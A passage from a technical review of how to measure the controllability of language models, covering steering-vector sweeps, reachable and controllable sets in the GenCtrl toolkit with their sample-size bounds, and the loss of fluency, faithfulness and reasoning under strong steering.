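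Since a sweep uses the same prompts at every α, the researcher can calculate each prompt's change from the unsteered model and then the standard error of those changes. This removes much of the variation between prompts. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study. At a temperature of zero, the model always answers a yes-or-no question "yes" if the probability of "yes" is 0.51 and "no" if it is 0.49, so each prompt's S-shaped curve becomes a step.

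### Measures of the curve, and what an average hides

Suppose a sweep over four prompts gives these log-odds for the target:

| Prompt | α = −2 | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Average | −2.5 | −1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The average is a perfect straight line, but on prompt D the control works backwards. Five common measures show the difference:

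| Measure | Definition | On the average curve | On the separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | Slope of the best-fitting line through the log-odds | 1.25 | 2, 2, 2 and −1 |
| Range covered | Highest minus lowest probability | 0.52 | 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.76 |
| Monotonicity | Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of α with that of the readout | 1 | 1, 1, 1 and −1 |
| Calibration | Mean absolute error between the requested and obtained probability | 0 for a request of 0.71 | 0.22 for the same request |
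| Wrong sign | Share of prompts on which the readout moves against α | None visible | 25% |

The range and calibration error of the average curve are calculated from the average of the four probabilities. At α = 1, the four probabilities are 0.88, 0.73, 0.95 and 0.27, and their average is 0.71.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) summarize steerability with the slope in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They fit it to the mean difference between the logits of two answers, which equals the log-odds if only those answers are possible. They warn that averaging discards information about individual examples. The slope also depends on the range of α, because values beyond the straight part of the curve flatten the fitted line.

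Setting α to 1 doesn't request any particular probability, so before measuring calibration, the researcher has to use the validation curve to choose an α for each requested value. *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for testing controllability, calculates monotonicity and calibration separately for each starting prompt. It also gives a reference point of 1/3, the mean absolute error if requests and results were both random and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

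An average can also look gradual when no single prompt responds gradually. If ten prompts each jump from a probability of 0 to 1, but at different values of α, the average climbs in ten steps of 0.1. At an average of 0.5, five prompts always produce the target and five never do. Such a control can switch the target on or off for each prompt but cannot set an intermediate probability.

### A topic sweep

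Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, ran a sweep with all three kinds of evidence (likelihoods, a judge and perplexity). They studied topic models, which find recurring topics in a collection of documents. They described each topic by features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, rather than by its typical words, as traditional topic models do. To get a steering vector for a topic, they added up the directions of its features, weighted by importance, and rescaled the sum to length 1.

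At every layer and token position, the program removes the part of the activation that already lies along this vector, then adds αv. Setting α to zero therefore suppresses the topic, so measuring the unsteered model requires a separate run.

The researchers tested α values of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on topics from eight collections, including news articles, poems and Reddit comments. To measure the win rate, they had the model write steered texts at different strengths and an equal number of unsteered texts from the same prompt. GPT-4o mini then picked the text most relevant to the topic. Picking any steered text counted as a win, so random choices would give 50%. For their version of latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model, the win rate was between 84% and 99% in every collection.

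The breakdown by strength is more useful for choosing α:

| α | Share of the judge's choices, all collections | Perplexity, news articles | Perplexity, Reddit comments | Subject of a sample text for a sports topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 8.2% (all unsteered texts together) | 6.24 | 6.25 | – |
| 10 | 2.8% | 6.34 | 6.31 | The customs of a place |
| 20 | 8.4% | 6.72 | 6.61 | The COVID-19 outbreak |
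| 30 | 17.9% | 7.49 | 7.83 | The NBA draft |
| 40 | 28.0% | 8.61 | 10.68 | A basketball all-star game |
| 50 | 34.5% | 11.02 | 20.13 | A college basketball player |

Strengths of 30 and above account for 80% of the judge's choices, while an α of 10 has little effect. The overall win rate does not show this because one strong text is enough for a win. Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that steering preserves fluency is fair for the lower strengths, but the strengths that expressed the topic most clearly also reduced fluency the most. At α = 50, perplexity was between 1.8 and 3.2 times its unsteered value, depending on the collection.

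For the likelihood readout, they compared existing documents about the topic with documents about other topics:

Δℓ(α) = average of ln[p(on-topic document; α) / p(off-topic document; α)]

Δℓ was negative at α = 0, where the program had removed the topic, and generally rose with α. Vectors built from all of a topic's features had a larger effect than those built from the top one, five or ten. The published plots show the direction of the effect more clearly than its exact size. A difference in document length could also make Δℓ positive or negative under this formula, so the change in Δℓ with α is more informative than its sign.

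The readouts gave conflicting results for a version based on another topic model, BERTopic. Its win rates were 85% to 99%, but on-topic documents did not always become relatively more likely as α rose. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the cause is how this version weights its features, but they do not establish this. The sweep also did not include negative values of α or random vectors, so it cannot show how much of the effect is specific to each topic's direction.

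### Measuring several attributes at once

All the measures so far track one target. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) scored every text for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, using fixed formulas instead of a judge. They rescaled each score to between 0 and 1. Each text is then a point in a four-dimensional space, and a request to rewrite it specifies a move to another point.

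The steering error is the distance between the requested point and the one the model reaches. Chang and colleagues split it into miscalibration and orthogonality. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction divided by the size of the requested change, and orthogonality is the share of the actual movement at right angles to the request. Suppose a user asks to raise reading difficulty from 0.3 to 0.7 and keep formality at 0.3, but the rewrite scores 0.5 for reading difficulty and 0.6 for formality. The steering error is 0.36, miscalibration is 0.5 and orthogonality is 0.83. A test of reading difficulty alone would record half the requested change and miss the larger change in formality.

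They applied these measures to requests in words, such as "make this slightly more formal", rather than to a numeric control. The main test used 64 source texts with 32 requests each, and the models dated from 2023 to 2025. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random results. Median miscalibration was lower for larger models, falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Off-target changes hardly improved, and even Llama 3.3 70B, the best model on this measure, had a median orthogonality of 0.718.

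Reading difficulty and formality tended to move together. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read, without asking for a change in formality, the text usually became more formal too. The median error was 0.535 when they asked for the two attributes to move in opposite directions and 0.404 when they asked for the same direction.

More detailed prompts improved calibration but left large off-target changes. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest error worked better, but doubling the number of rewrites reduced the median error by at most 0.031. Chang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B on reading difficulty and formality only, with the steering error as a penalty. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, almost entirely because calibration improved. Orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160.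 This comparison makes the original model look better than it was, because it avoided off-target changes in 13% of cases by copying the source text unchanged.

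## Testing controllability formally: which outputs can be reached, and from which prompts

A response curve that rises with α shows that a control has an effect, but not that a user can get a particular result with it. Suppose turning up a sentiment control raises the probability of positive text from 0.1 to 0.6 on one prompt and from 0.5 to 0.95 on another. The average curve rises from 0.30 to about 0.78. But no value of α gives a probability of 0.8 on the first prompt or 0.3 on the second, and only probabilities between 0.5 and 0.6 can be reached on both. If either curve jumps, some of those may also be unreachable.

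Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs can bring a system such as an aircraft to a desired state, defines two sets that describe which outputs can be reached. The reachable set of a starting prompt contains every readout value that some allowed input can produce from it. The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from all starting prompts. In the example, the two reachable sets run from 0.1 to 0.6 and from 0.5 to 0.95, so the controllable set runs from 0.5 to 0.6.

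Requiring success from every prompt is often too strict. An example in *GenCtrl* has four starting prompts, followed by a request for a sentence of a given length, from 1 to 10. The results could look like this:

| Starting prompt | Lengths that some request can produce |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 3, 5, 8 |
| "Hi" | 2, 3, 5 |
| "Hello" | 2, 3, 8 |
| "Hey" | 2, 5, 8 |

No length is reachable from all four prompts, so the strict controllable set is empty. But each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 is reachable from three of them. If a share f = 0.25 of the prompts may fail, the controllable set is therefore {2, 3, 5, 8}. (The original symbol for this share is α, but f avoids confusion with the control value.)

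### Two control-theory papers from 2023

A review by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), *When control meets large language models*, describes control theory and language model research as converging faster from 2023 onward. Two papers from 2023 examined which outputs a model can be prompted to produce.

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, asked whether a person can steer a chatbot into any state by choosing prompts. At a high enough temperature, a model can produce any sequence of tokens, however unlikely, so reachability alone shows little about control. They therefore called a model controllable only if, for every meaningful sentence, some input leads to it with probability close to 1. They defined meaningful sentences as those that someone could assemble from pieces of text on the internet.

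Soatto and colleagues proved two conditions for controlling the last few tokens of a conversation. The necessary condition is that, whatever the most recent tokens are, some choice of the earlier text can make any given token come next. The sufficient condition, which is much stronger, is that when the rest of the text is fixed, each choice of token at one particular position leads to a different next token, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 different continuations. They did not show that any real model meets the sufficient condition. Their conclusion that chatbots are controllable rests on the assumption that a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings almost one to one.

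Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, objected that the restriction to meaningful sentences makes these results hard to use in practice. They allowed any sequence of tokens as a prompt, including nonsense, and removed randomness by always taking the model's most likely next token.

Their theorem concerns a single self-attention layer, which mixes contributions from the prompt and from the fixed text after it. Let d be the size of the part of the layer's output for the fixed text alone that lies at right angles to the desired output. The prompt has to cancel this part, and the most it can contribute is proportional to its length. The desired output is therefore unreachable if

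d > L · c

where L is the number of prompt tokens and c depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the largest allowed size of a prompt token's vector. A smaller d does not make the output reachable. The theorem also leaves out the feedforward components and the residual stream, so it sets no limit on what a complete model can write.

Bhargava and colleagues then searched for prompts that would make a chosen token the most likely continuation of a Wikipedia passage. With prompts of up to 10 tokens, they succeeded for the passage's real next token in over 97% of 5,000 cases on each of three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. For the 75 tokens to which the model assigned the highest probability, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, the success rate on Falcon 7B was only 46%, although a prompt of four tokens or fewer was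 enough for some of the least likely tokens.

The percentages from Bhargava and colleagues are lower bounds, because the search can miss a prompt that works, and they cover only one generated token. Even so, the 46% figure casts doubt on whether real models meet Soatto and colleagues' sufficient condition, under which changing a single token would always be enough.

A reachable output is also of little use to someone who cannot find the input that produces it. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) sampled outputs from a model and asked people to reproduce them by prompting the same model. Every target was therefore one the model could produce. Across ten image models, independent raters judged 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases; 50% would mean no progress. A smaller study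 of language models gave similar results.

### A conversation as a control process

In January 2026, researchers at Apple, Pompeu Fabra University and Stanford released *GenCtrl*, a method and software toolkit that estimate reachable and controllable sets by sampling. The method needs neither the model's weights nor any assumption about how the model works.

The researchers describe a conversation as a control process that advances in turns. The state is at first the starting prompt, x₀, and later the model's response, xₜ. The input, uₜ, is whatever the user adds at that turn, such as a request or a correction. The model φ produces the next response, and h is the readout:

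xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀)

yₜ = h(xₜ)

For example, a user asks for a string of 5 characters and the model writes "A string", which has 8. The user reports the error, and the model writes "Cake", which has 4. After another correction it writes "Cakes", which has 5, so 5 is in the reachable set at turn 3.

A score such as formality is continuous, but a model writes discrete tokens, so only a countable number of scores can occur. If outputs had to match a target score exactly, almost every target would be unreachable. The researchers therefore set a tolerance, γ, and divide the range into bins of that width. A tolerance of 0.1 on a score from 0 to 1 gives N = 10 bins. They also set a threshold, p, and ignore bins with probability below p, since no finite sample can rule out very rare outcomes.

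The first algorithm estimates the reachable set of one starting prompt:

1. Draw m input sequences at random from a chosen distribution, such as requests for a formality spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Run the conversation with each sequence up to turn t, and score the last response.
3. Return all the scores, each widened by γ in both directions.

The second algorithm draws k starting prompts at random, runs the first algorithm on each, and keeps only the values that appear in all k estimates.

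The widening in the third step makes the test fairly easy to pass. With γ = 0.1, scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are enough to cover the range from 0 to 1.

### How many samples the test needs

A bin with a probability of at least p escapes one sample with a probability of at most 1 − p, and all m samples with a probability of at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one of up to N such bins is then at most N(1 − p)^m. Keeping this below a chosen error probability δ_R requires

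m ≥ max(N, ln(δ_R/N) / ln(1 − p))

With 10 bins, p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.05, the bound gives 104 samples. The researchers checked it on Gemma 3 4B, using 10,000 responses to approximate the true distribution, and found that about 40 samples would have been enough. The bound is conservative because it must hold for every model and distribution.

The number of starting prompts follows from a similar argument. If fewer than a share 1 − f of all prompts can reach a value, then the chance that k random prompts all reach it is below (1 − f)^k. The second bound allows an error ε from values that the estimate wrongly includes, and a probability δ_C of exceeding that error:

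k ≥ ln(ε · δ_C) / ln(1 − f)

The overall confidence is at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k, because the result depends on having enough prompts and on all k reachable sets being right.

Suppose a researcher wants 95% overall confidence, with f = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. A simple choice is to give half of the 5% error probability to each part:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts, with δ_C = 0.025 | ln(0.05 × 0.025) / ln(0.9) = 63.4 | k = 64 |
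| Error probability for each prompt | 0.025 / 64 | δ_R = 0.00039 |
| Samples for each prompt | ln(0.00039 / 10) / ln(0.95) = 197.9 | m = 198 |
| Total | 64 × 198 | 12,672 conversations |
| Overall confidence | 0.975 × (1 − 0.00039)^64 | 0.951 |

Accepting a 5% error probability for each prompt would reduce m from 198 to 104. However, the guaranteed minimum chance that all 64 estimates are right would be only 0.95^64, or 0.038, and the overall confidence would fall to 0.037. Returning to m = 198, which nearly doubles the samples, restores the overall confidence to 0.951 because the probability of missing a bin shrinks exponentially with m.

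The toolkit searches for the way to divide the error that needs the fewest samples. For the same settings, *GenCtrl* used 61 prompts with 204 samples each, for a total of 12,444 samples.

A test needs many more samples when it covers several attributes at once. If each attribute has 10 bins, two attributes give 100 combinations, and p can be at most 0.01, the probability of each combination when all are equally likely. At δ_R = 0.05, one prompt then needs 757 samples instead of 104. Four attributes, as in the tests by Chang and colleagues, would need about 122,000. The researchers note that real attributes often move together, which reduces the number of combinations that occur, but they describe the problem as open.

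One example in the paper understates the number of samples needed. It tests whether prompts can bring toxicity into the range from 0 to 0.4, with 8 bins, p = 0.001 and 95% confidence, and gives a minimum of 2,204 samples. The formula gives 5,073. With 2,204 samples, the guaranteed confidence would be only about 12%.

### What a pass or a failure means

The second algorithm is stricter about prompts than the definition it is meant to estimate. If f is 0.1, a value that 95% of prompts can reach belongs in the controllable set, but the algorithm keeps it only if all 64 sampled prompts reach it. When the individual reachable sets are accurate, the probability of this is 0.95^64, or about 4%. This contradicts the researchers' claim that the method has no false negatives. In the example with four openings, the algorithm would return an empty set, although four lengths are reachable from 75% of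 the prompts.

It is also more lenient about rare outcomes. The first algorithm returns every score it finds, including those from bins below the 5% threshold. An outcome with a 4% probability will almost certainly appear at least once in 198 samples. The proof of the second bound assumes that the estimated reachable sets contain no such extra values, so the bound's guarantee against wrongly included values doesn't fully cover the algorithm as written.

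"Fully controllable" therefore means that, from every starting prompt in the test, the model came within 0.1 of every score at least once. The toolkit saves every conversation, so a user can also calculate what share of prompts reached each bin and how often they reached it.

A model can pass this test without giving users the value they request. If its output is deterministic, it passes if each value can be reached by some request, even if a request for 0.3 gives 0.8. If its output is random, it could ignore the request and pass by chance. Two of the image models in the experiments covered the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and obtained saturation was below 0.1.

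SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, failed the controllability test when the researchers asked it for even or odd numbers. Its average accuracy was close to perfect, but its success depended on the starting prompt.

### Controlling formality by prompting

In the main experiment, the researchers asked three chat models, SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, to write a very short story with a given formality. Mistral 7B wrote the starting prompts, which were conversation openings unrelated to formality. A trained classifier scored each story's formality from 0 to 1. If the score didn't match the requested one, the next message said whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave both scores. Each conversation had up to five turns, and the models always generated the most likely next token.

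With only an instruction (0-shot prompting), none of the three models was fully controllable after five turns. The controllable sets grew during the conversation, but all three models tended to write too formally. In 5-shot prompting, the first request also included five example sentences, with formalities of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. After five turns, the controllable set covered the whole range for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and 57% of it for SmolLM3. Qwen3 was the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09.

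Qwen3 and Gemma 3 had larger controllable sets after one turn with examples than after five turns with feedback but no examples. The opposite was true for SmolLM3.

The feedback also did not bring the models steadily closer to the target. Scores often overshot it, especially with Qwen3 and Gemma 3 in the 5-shot setting, even though each correction stated the exact error. In three published conversations, Qwen3 mostly picked the example closest to the request and changed a few words at a time. For a request of 25.65%, it first wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%, and then a sentence about rain that scored 25.24%. For a request of 96.31%, it scored between 99.6% and 99.8% in every turn, and its last answer was identical to its second. That conversation still counts as reaching its target because the error is well within the tolerance of 0.1.

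To test the effect of model size, the researchers gave the 0-shot task to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The controllable set kept growing through the largest model. Calibration improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and little after 4 billion. At 14 billion, the average error was still about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for chance.

Random outputs are an easy baseline to beat. A model that ignored the request and always wrote text with a formality of 0.5 would also have an average error of 0.25. The 14-billion-parameter model did respond to the request, since its scores correlated with the requested values, but its error was no smaller than if it had always written at 0.5.

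Results on one task were a poor guide to results on the next. When the researchers asked for sentences with an average word length between 2 and 10 letters, with five examples, the controllable set covered 61% of the range for Gemma 3, 18% for SmolLM3 and 7% for Qwen3, which had been the best model on formality. Qwen3 often wrote stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat".

### From prompts to steering vectors

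All of these experiments control the model by prompting, but the bounds apply to any control, so the same test would work for a steering vector. A researcher would draw values of α at random from a chosen range, generate and score one response at each, and repeat for every starting prompt. This would take 12,672 responses, compared with 448 for an ordinary sweep of 64 prompts and seven values of α.

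The guarantee would hold only for the chosen distribution of α, population of prompts and readout. Suppose α is drawn uniformly from −10 to 10, and a moderately positive tone appears only when α is between 1.0 and 1.5. That tone then has a probability of 2.5%, below the 5% threshold, so the guarantee does not cover it. Narrowing the range of α to between −2 and 2 raises the probability to 12.5%, although neither the model nor the steering vector has changed. Replacing the formality classifier or testing longer prompts would also require a new run.

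Results for prompting don't carry over to steering either. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, for a model trained from random initial weights, the probability that a steered activation exactly matches one produced by any prompt is zero. This is because steering adds a vector in a continuous space, where the activations that prompts can produce form only a countable set. The proof also covers steering vectors computed as a difference of means. Even a vector designed to force a match at one token position will almost surely fail to match at the next.

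Mishra and colleagues conclude that success with steering is not evidence that a prompt could cause the same behaviour. That caution is reasonable, but their theorem does not show that steering and prompting produce different outputs. Suppose prompts can produce activations of 0, 1 and 2, and the readout rounds to the nearest whole number. Steering from 0 to 0.9 gives an activation that no prompt can produce, but the readout is 1, which a prompt can also produce. Steering and prompting could therefore have identical reachable sets for sentiment even though their activations never coincide. Finding out whether they do requires testing both with the same starting prompts and readout.

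## Loss of fluency and accuracy at high control values

A control can reach the requested readout value and still produce useless text. A summary may score as very positive because the model invented good news or repeated the same cheerful word. Summaries are useful for studying this damage because a reader can check them against the source.

### How summaries break down

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered thirteen Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chat conversations (the SAMSum dataset), news articles (NEWTS) and scientific papers from arXiv. The researchers built difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, and tested eleven values of α from −5 to 5, usually on 250 texts per setting.

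Topic, sentiment and readability changed at moderate steering strengths. Toxicity hardly changed until α reached about 2, when the text was already degrading. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training.

High control values can damage the output in two stages. First, the model invents facts that fit the target. One news article reported that the airline Finnair had faced criticism over its flights in Ukrainian airspace. At α = 1.5 on the sentiment vector, Llama 3.2 1B wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". At larger values, the model repeats words associated with the vector. Strong steering towards toxicity turned a summary about household energy bills into a single repeated swear word.

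Other problems can appear earlier. The Finnair summary was already awkward at α = −1.5, with the phrase "the failure of the pilots to fly by the safety of the pilots". Xu and colleagues say that models ignore instructions and drift from the context more often as control gets stronger. In the large-α limit, the output no longer depends on the prompt. The problems therefore appear in roughly this order: awkward wording, drift from the instruction, invented facts, repetition and finally text unrelated to the prompt.

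A sweep by Braun and colleagues shows that these stages overlap. GPT-5 mini rated the summaries from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the source and for fluency. Distinct-2 is the share of adjacent word pairs that are distinct, so a lower value means more repetition.

| α | Faithfulness | Fluency | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
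| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Braun and colleagues say that substantial damage occurs when α is above 2 or below −2, but in this sweep fluency had already fallen by more than half at α = 2. At α = 1.5, fluency had also fallen further than faithfulness, which doesn't fit a pattern in which the model first invents facts and then repeats itself. However, this sweep appears to have steered readability, and a change of style is less likely to make the model invent facts than a change of sentiment.

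A human check of 25 news summaries per setting supports that distinction. With Llama 3.2 1B, the number of contradictions of the source rose from 4 without steering to 10 at α = −1.5 and 9 at α = 1.5 on the sentiment vector. On the readability vector, it rose to 7 and 5 at the same values. Llama 3.1 8B made fewer errors, with 1 contradiction without steering, 3 and 4 under sentiment steering, and 2 under readability steering at α = −1.5. The counts are small, especially for the larger model. A plausible explanation for the increase is that a model steered to sound positive about bad news must omit or invent details.

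### Why perplexity alone misleads

Measuring perplexity can fail to detect the repetition stage entirely. If a model is stuck in a loop and gives each repeated word a probability of 0.95, the perplexity of that stretch is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, far lower than that of ordinary prose. A researcher who watches only for a rise in perplexity could conclude that the text had become more fluent.

It is better to compute perplexity with the unsteered model or a separate one, because a steered model tends to assign high probability to the words it favours. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used the unsteered model to measure the cross-entropy of steered answers. They scored only the first 50 tokens to make answers of different lengths comparable. A loop that started later would therefore not affect the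 result.

In ten-turn conversations steered towards compassion with a fixed control value α, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a response rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn. In single answers, α values of 4 and above increased the average length from about 360 to 1,000 tokens.

Distinct-2 measures repetition by dividing the number of different adjacent word pairs in a text by the total number of pairs. "The show was good and the show was good" has eight pairs, of which five are different, so its score is 0.625. But simple language also reuses words, so the score can fall when a readability control is working as intended.

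Braun and colleagues also compared each summary with one written by a person, using ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares meanings using a model's internal vectors. The human-written summaries are fairly neutral, so a summary that correctly stresses the good news may score lower. An invented fact in fluent prose may barely lower the score on any of these measures, so finding it requires checking the summary against the source.

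### Loss of knowledge and reasoning

Steering can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the target. In an early measurement of this effect, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (*Steering Without Side Effects*, 2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be more cautious about harmful requests and tested its general ability on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. In their set-up, negative values of α increase caution.

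| α | MT-Bench score | Success rate of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 92% |
| −0.25 | 6.24 | 88% |
| −0.5 | 6.05 | 86% |
| −0.75 | 4.67 | 74% |

The attack starts a harmful answer for the model and lets the model continue it. The last increase in steering strength gave the largest gain in safety and caused about three quarters of the total loss in ability. Stickland and colleagues estimate that losing one point on MT-Bench is roughly equivalent to halving pre-training compute.

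*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi et al., 2026) tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, a commercial tool, on two Llama models. The tool uses a description of a behaviour to find relevant sparse-autoencoder features and choose their strengths. The researchers requested 14 behaviours, such as being funny or diplomatic, while the models reasoned through 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. GPT-4o mini rated each response out of 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the behaviour.

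| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79% |

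Accuracy varied widely around the averages, depending on the behaviour. On the smaller model, it was about 61% when Auto Steer made the answers concise, diplomatic or persuasive, but 32% for humour and 25% for an educational tone. Random guessing among four options would give 25%. The larger model's accuracy fell to 36% when it was steered to be motivational.

Some of this loss may be due to formatting errors. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model failed to put it in the required tag, though they note that such responses were usually also incoherent. They claim that a loss of coherence "directly predicts" a loss of reasoning ability, but the correlation across individual responses was only about 0.30, so coherence accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in accuracy.

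The Auto Steer experiments tested only the strengths that Auto Steer chose. The results are good evidence that these settings hurt performance on these questions, but they can't show whether weaker settings would have done so too. *What Can We Actually Steer?* cites work on a related method in which low strengths changed behaviour while preserving the model's abilities, and higher strengths progressively degraded them.

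### The cost of small control values

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a theorem about how this cost begins. It concerns cross-entropy, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. For values of α near zero, steering raises cross-entropy by approximately

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ · α² · average of Var(M)

M(z) is again the amount that one unit of α adds to the logit of token z, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues call a log-odds. For each context, Var(M) is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, weighted by their unsteered probabilities. The average is over all the contexts in the training data.

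The formula follows from the steered probabilities. In a single context, the average increase in the negative log-probability of the next token is

ln(Σ p(z, 0) · exp(αM(z))) − α · (average M)

For small α, the first term is approximately α · (average M) + ½α² · Var(M). The parts proportional to α cancel, leaving ½α² · Var(M). If M were the same for every token, the variance would be zero and steering would do no damage, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

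In the earlier example with "superb", "good" and "awful", the variance is 2.39. Cross-entropy rises by 0.012 at α = 0.1 and by 0.049 at α = 0.2, about four times as much. The approximation gets worse at larger values. At α = 2 the actual increase is 3.17, while the formula gives 4.78.

One reason to use small values of the control signal α is that the loss of fluency and accuracy shrinks faster than the intended effect. The log-odds of the target rise roughly in proportion to α, so halving a small α roughly halves the effect but cuts the loss to about a quarter.

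The theorem assumes a simplified linear model that has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly, but it doesn't require each concept to have its own separate set of tokens. Perfect training gives the unsteered model the lowest possible cross-entropy, so steering can only raise it. A real model is not exactly at that minimum, so a small push in one direction might improve its predictions slightly.

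The theorem also concerns average performance over all the training text, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that steering "necessarily degrades global performance" is compatible with gains on the target topic. For example, Turner and colleagues' wedding vector lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings, which means the model predicted them better.

The prediction was tested by measuring cross-entropy on one million tokens of web text from the FineWeb dataset, using the same eleven models as in the other experiments. Plotted against the control value α, the cross-entropy curves were U-shaped around zero and levelled off at large positive and negative values. The levelling off comes from the large-α limit for transformers. In the simplified model, which has no normalisation, cross-entropy would keep rising.

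The U shape is weaker support for the theorem than it looks, because almost any smooth curve with its minimum at zero is approximately quadratic near zero. A stricter test would compare the steepness of each measured curve with the variance that the theorem specifies.

### Activations outside the normal region

The theorem describes how output quality starts to fall, but not why a real model eventually writes nonsense. Xu and colleagues attribute the nonsense to activations leaving their normal region, which is also how they explain the bend in the preference log-odds of two prewritten answers. To measure the damage, they define a second quantity, utility, as the ability to give a coherent and relevant answer, whatever attitude the answer expresses. A restaurant review has high utility whether it praises or condemns the food, while a string of random words or an unrelated Python script has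 low utility.

They assume that the probability of each prewritten answer is the product of utility and preference:

P(positive answer) = P(utility) · P(positive preference)

P(negative answer) = P(utility) · P(negative preference)

The two preference probabilities sum to one, so adding the equations gives P(utility) as the sum of the two answers' probabilities. The utility log-odds is then

ln(P(utility) / (1 − P(utility)))

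Suppose the positive answer has a probability of 0.02 and the negative answer 0.03. Steering changes these to 0.03 and 0.002. The preference log-odds rises from −0.41 to 2.71, as intended, but the utility log-odds falls from −2.94 to −3.41.

A weakness of this definition is that it counts every other answer as a failure. If steering makes the model favour a third review that is just as good, measured utility falls even though text quality does not.

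In the experiments, the utility log-odds generally peaked near α = 0, stayed high over a narrow range, then fell and levelled off. Xu and colleagues fitted it with

utility log-odds = βD(α) + b

where D(α) is the same shrinking factor as in their preference formula. There is no term proportional to α because they assume that the steering vector itself points neither towards nor away from utility. R² was at least 0.96 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and method. But with eight adjustable numbers per curve, these fits are weak evidence for the explanation, like the preference fits.

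Stickland and colleagues tested more directly whether steering does damage because it produces activations that did not occur in the model's training. If so, training the model on such activations should help. The researchers applied random steering vectors while the model answered ordinary questions, and trained it to keep its output close to that of the original model. Their method, KL-then-steer, measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions.

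At α = −0.5, the retrained model scored 6.43 on MT-Bench and the original scored 6.05. At α = −0.75, the scores were 5.17 and 4.67, and the attack succeeded 74% of the time on both models. Retraining therefore removed most of the loss at α = −0.5 but only about a quarter of it at α = −0.75. This supports the idea that unfamiliar activations cause some of the damage, but the model may instead have learned to ignore the vectors on ordinary questions, which would also raise its score.

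### Reducing the damage

The simplest remedy is to use a smaller α and also ask for the target in the prompt. With Gemma 3 12B, Braun and colleagues shifted average sentiment by about 0.5 in either direction, on a scale from −1 to 1, by combining a prompt with an α of ±0.5. Steering alone required an α of about ±1.5 for the same shift. They concluded that moderate steering combined with prompting gave the best balance between control and quality.

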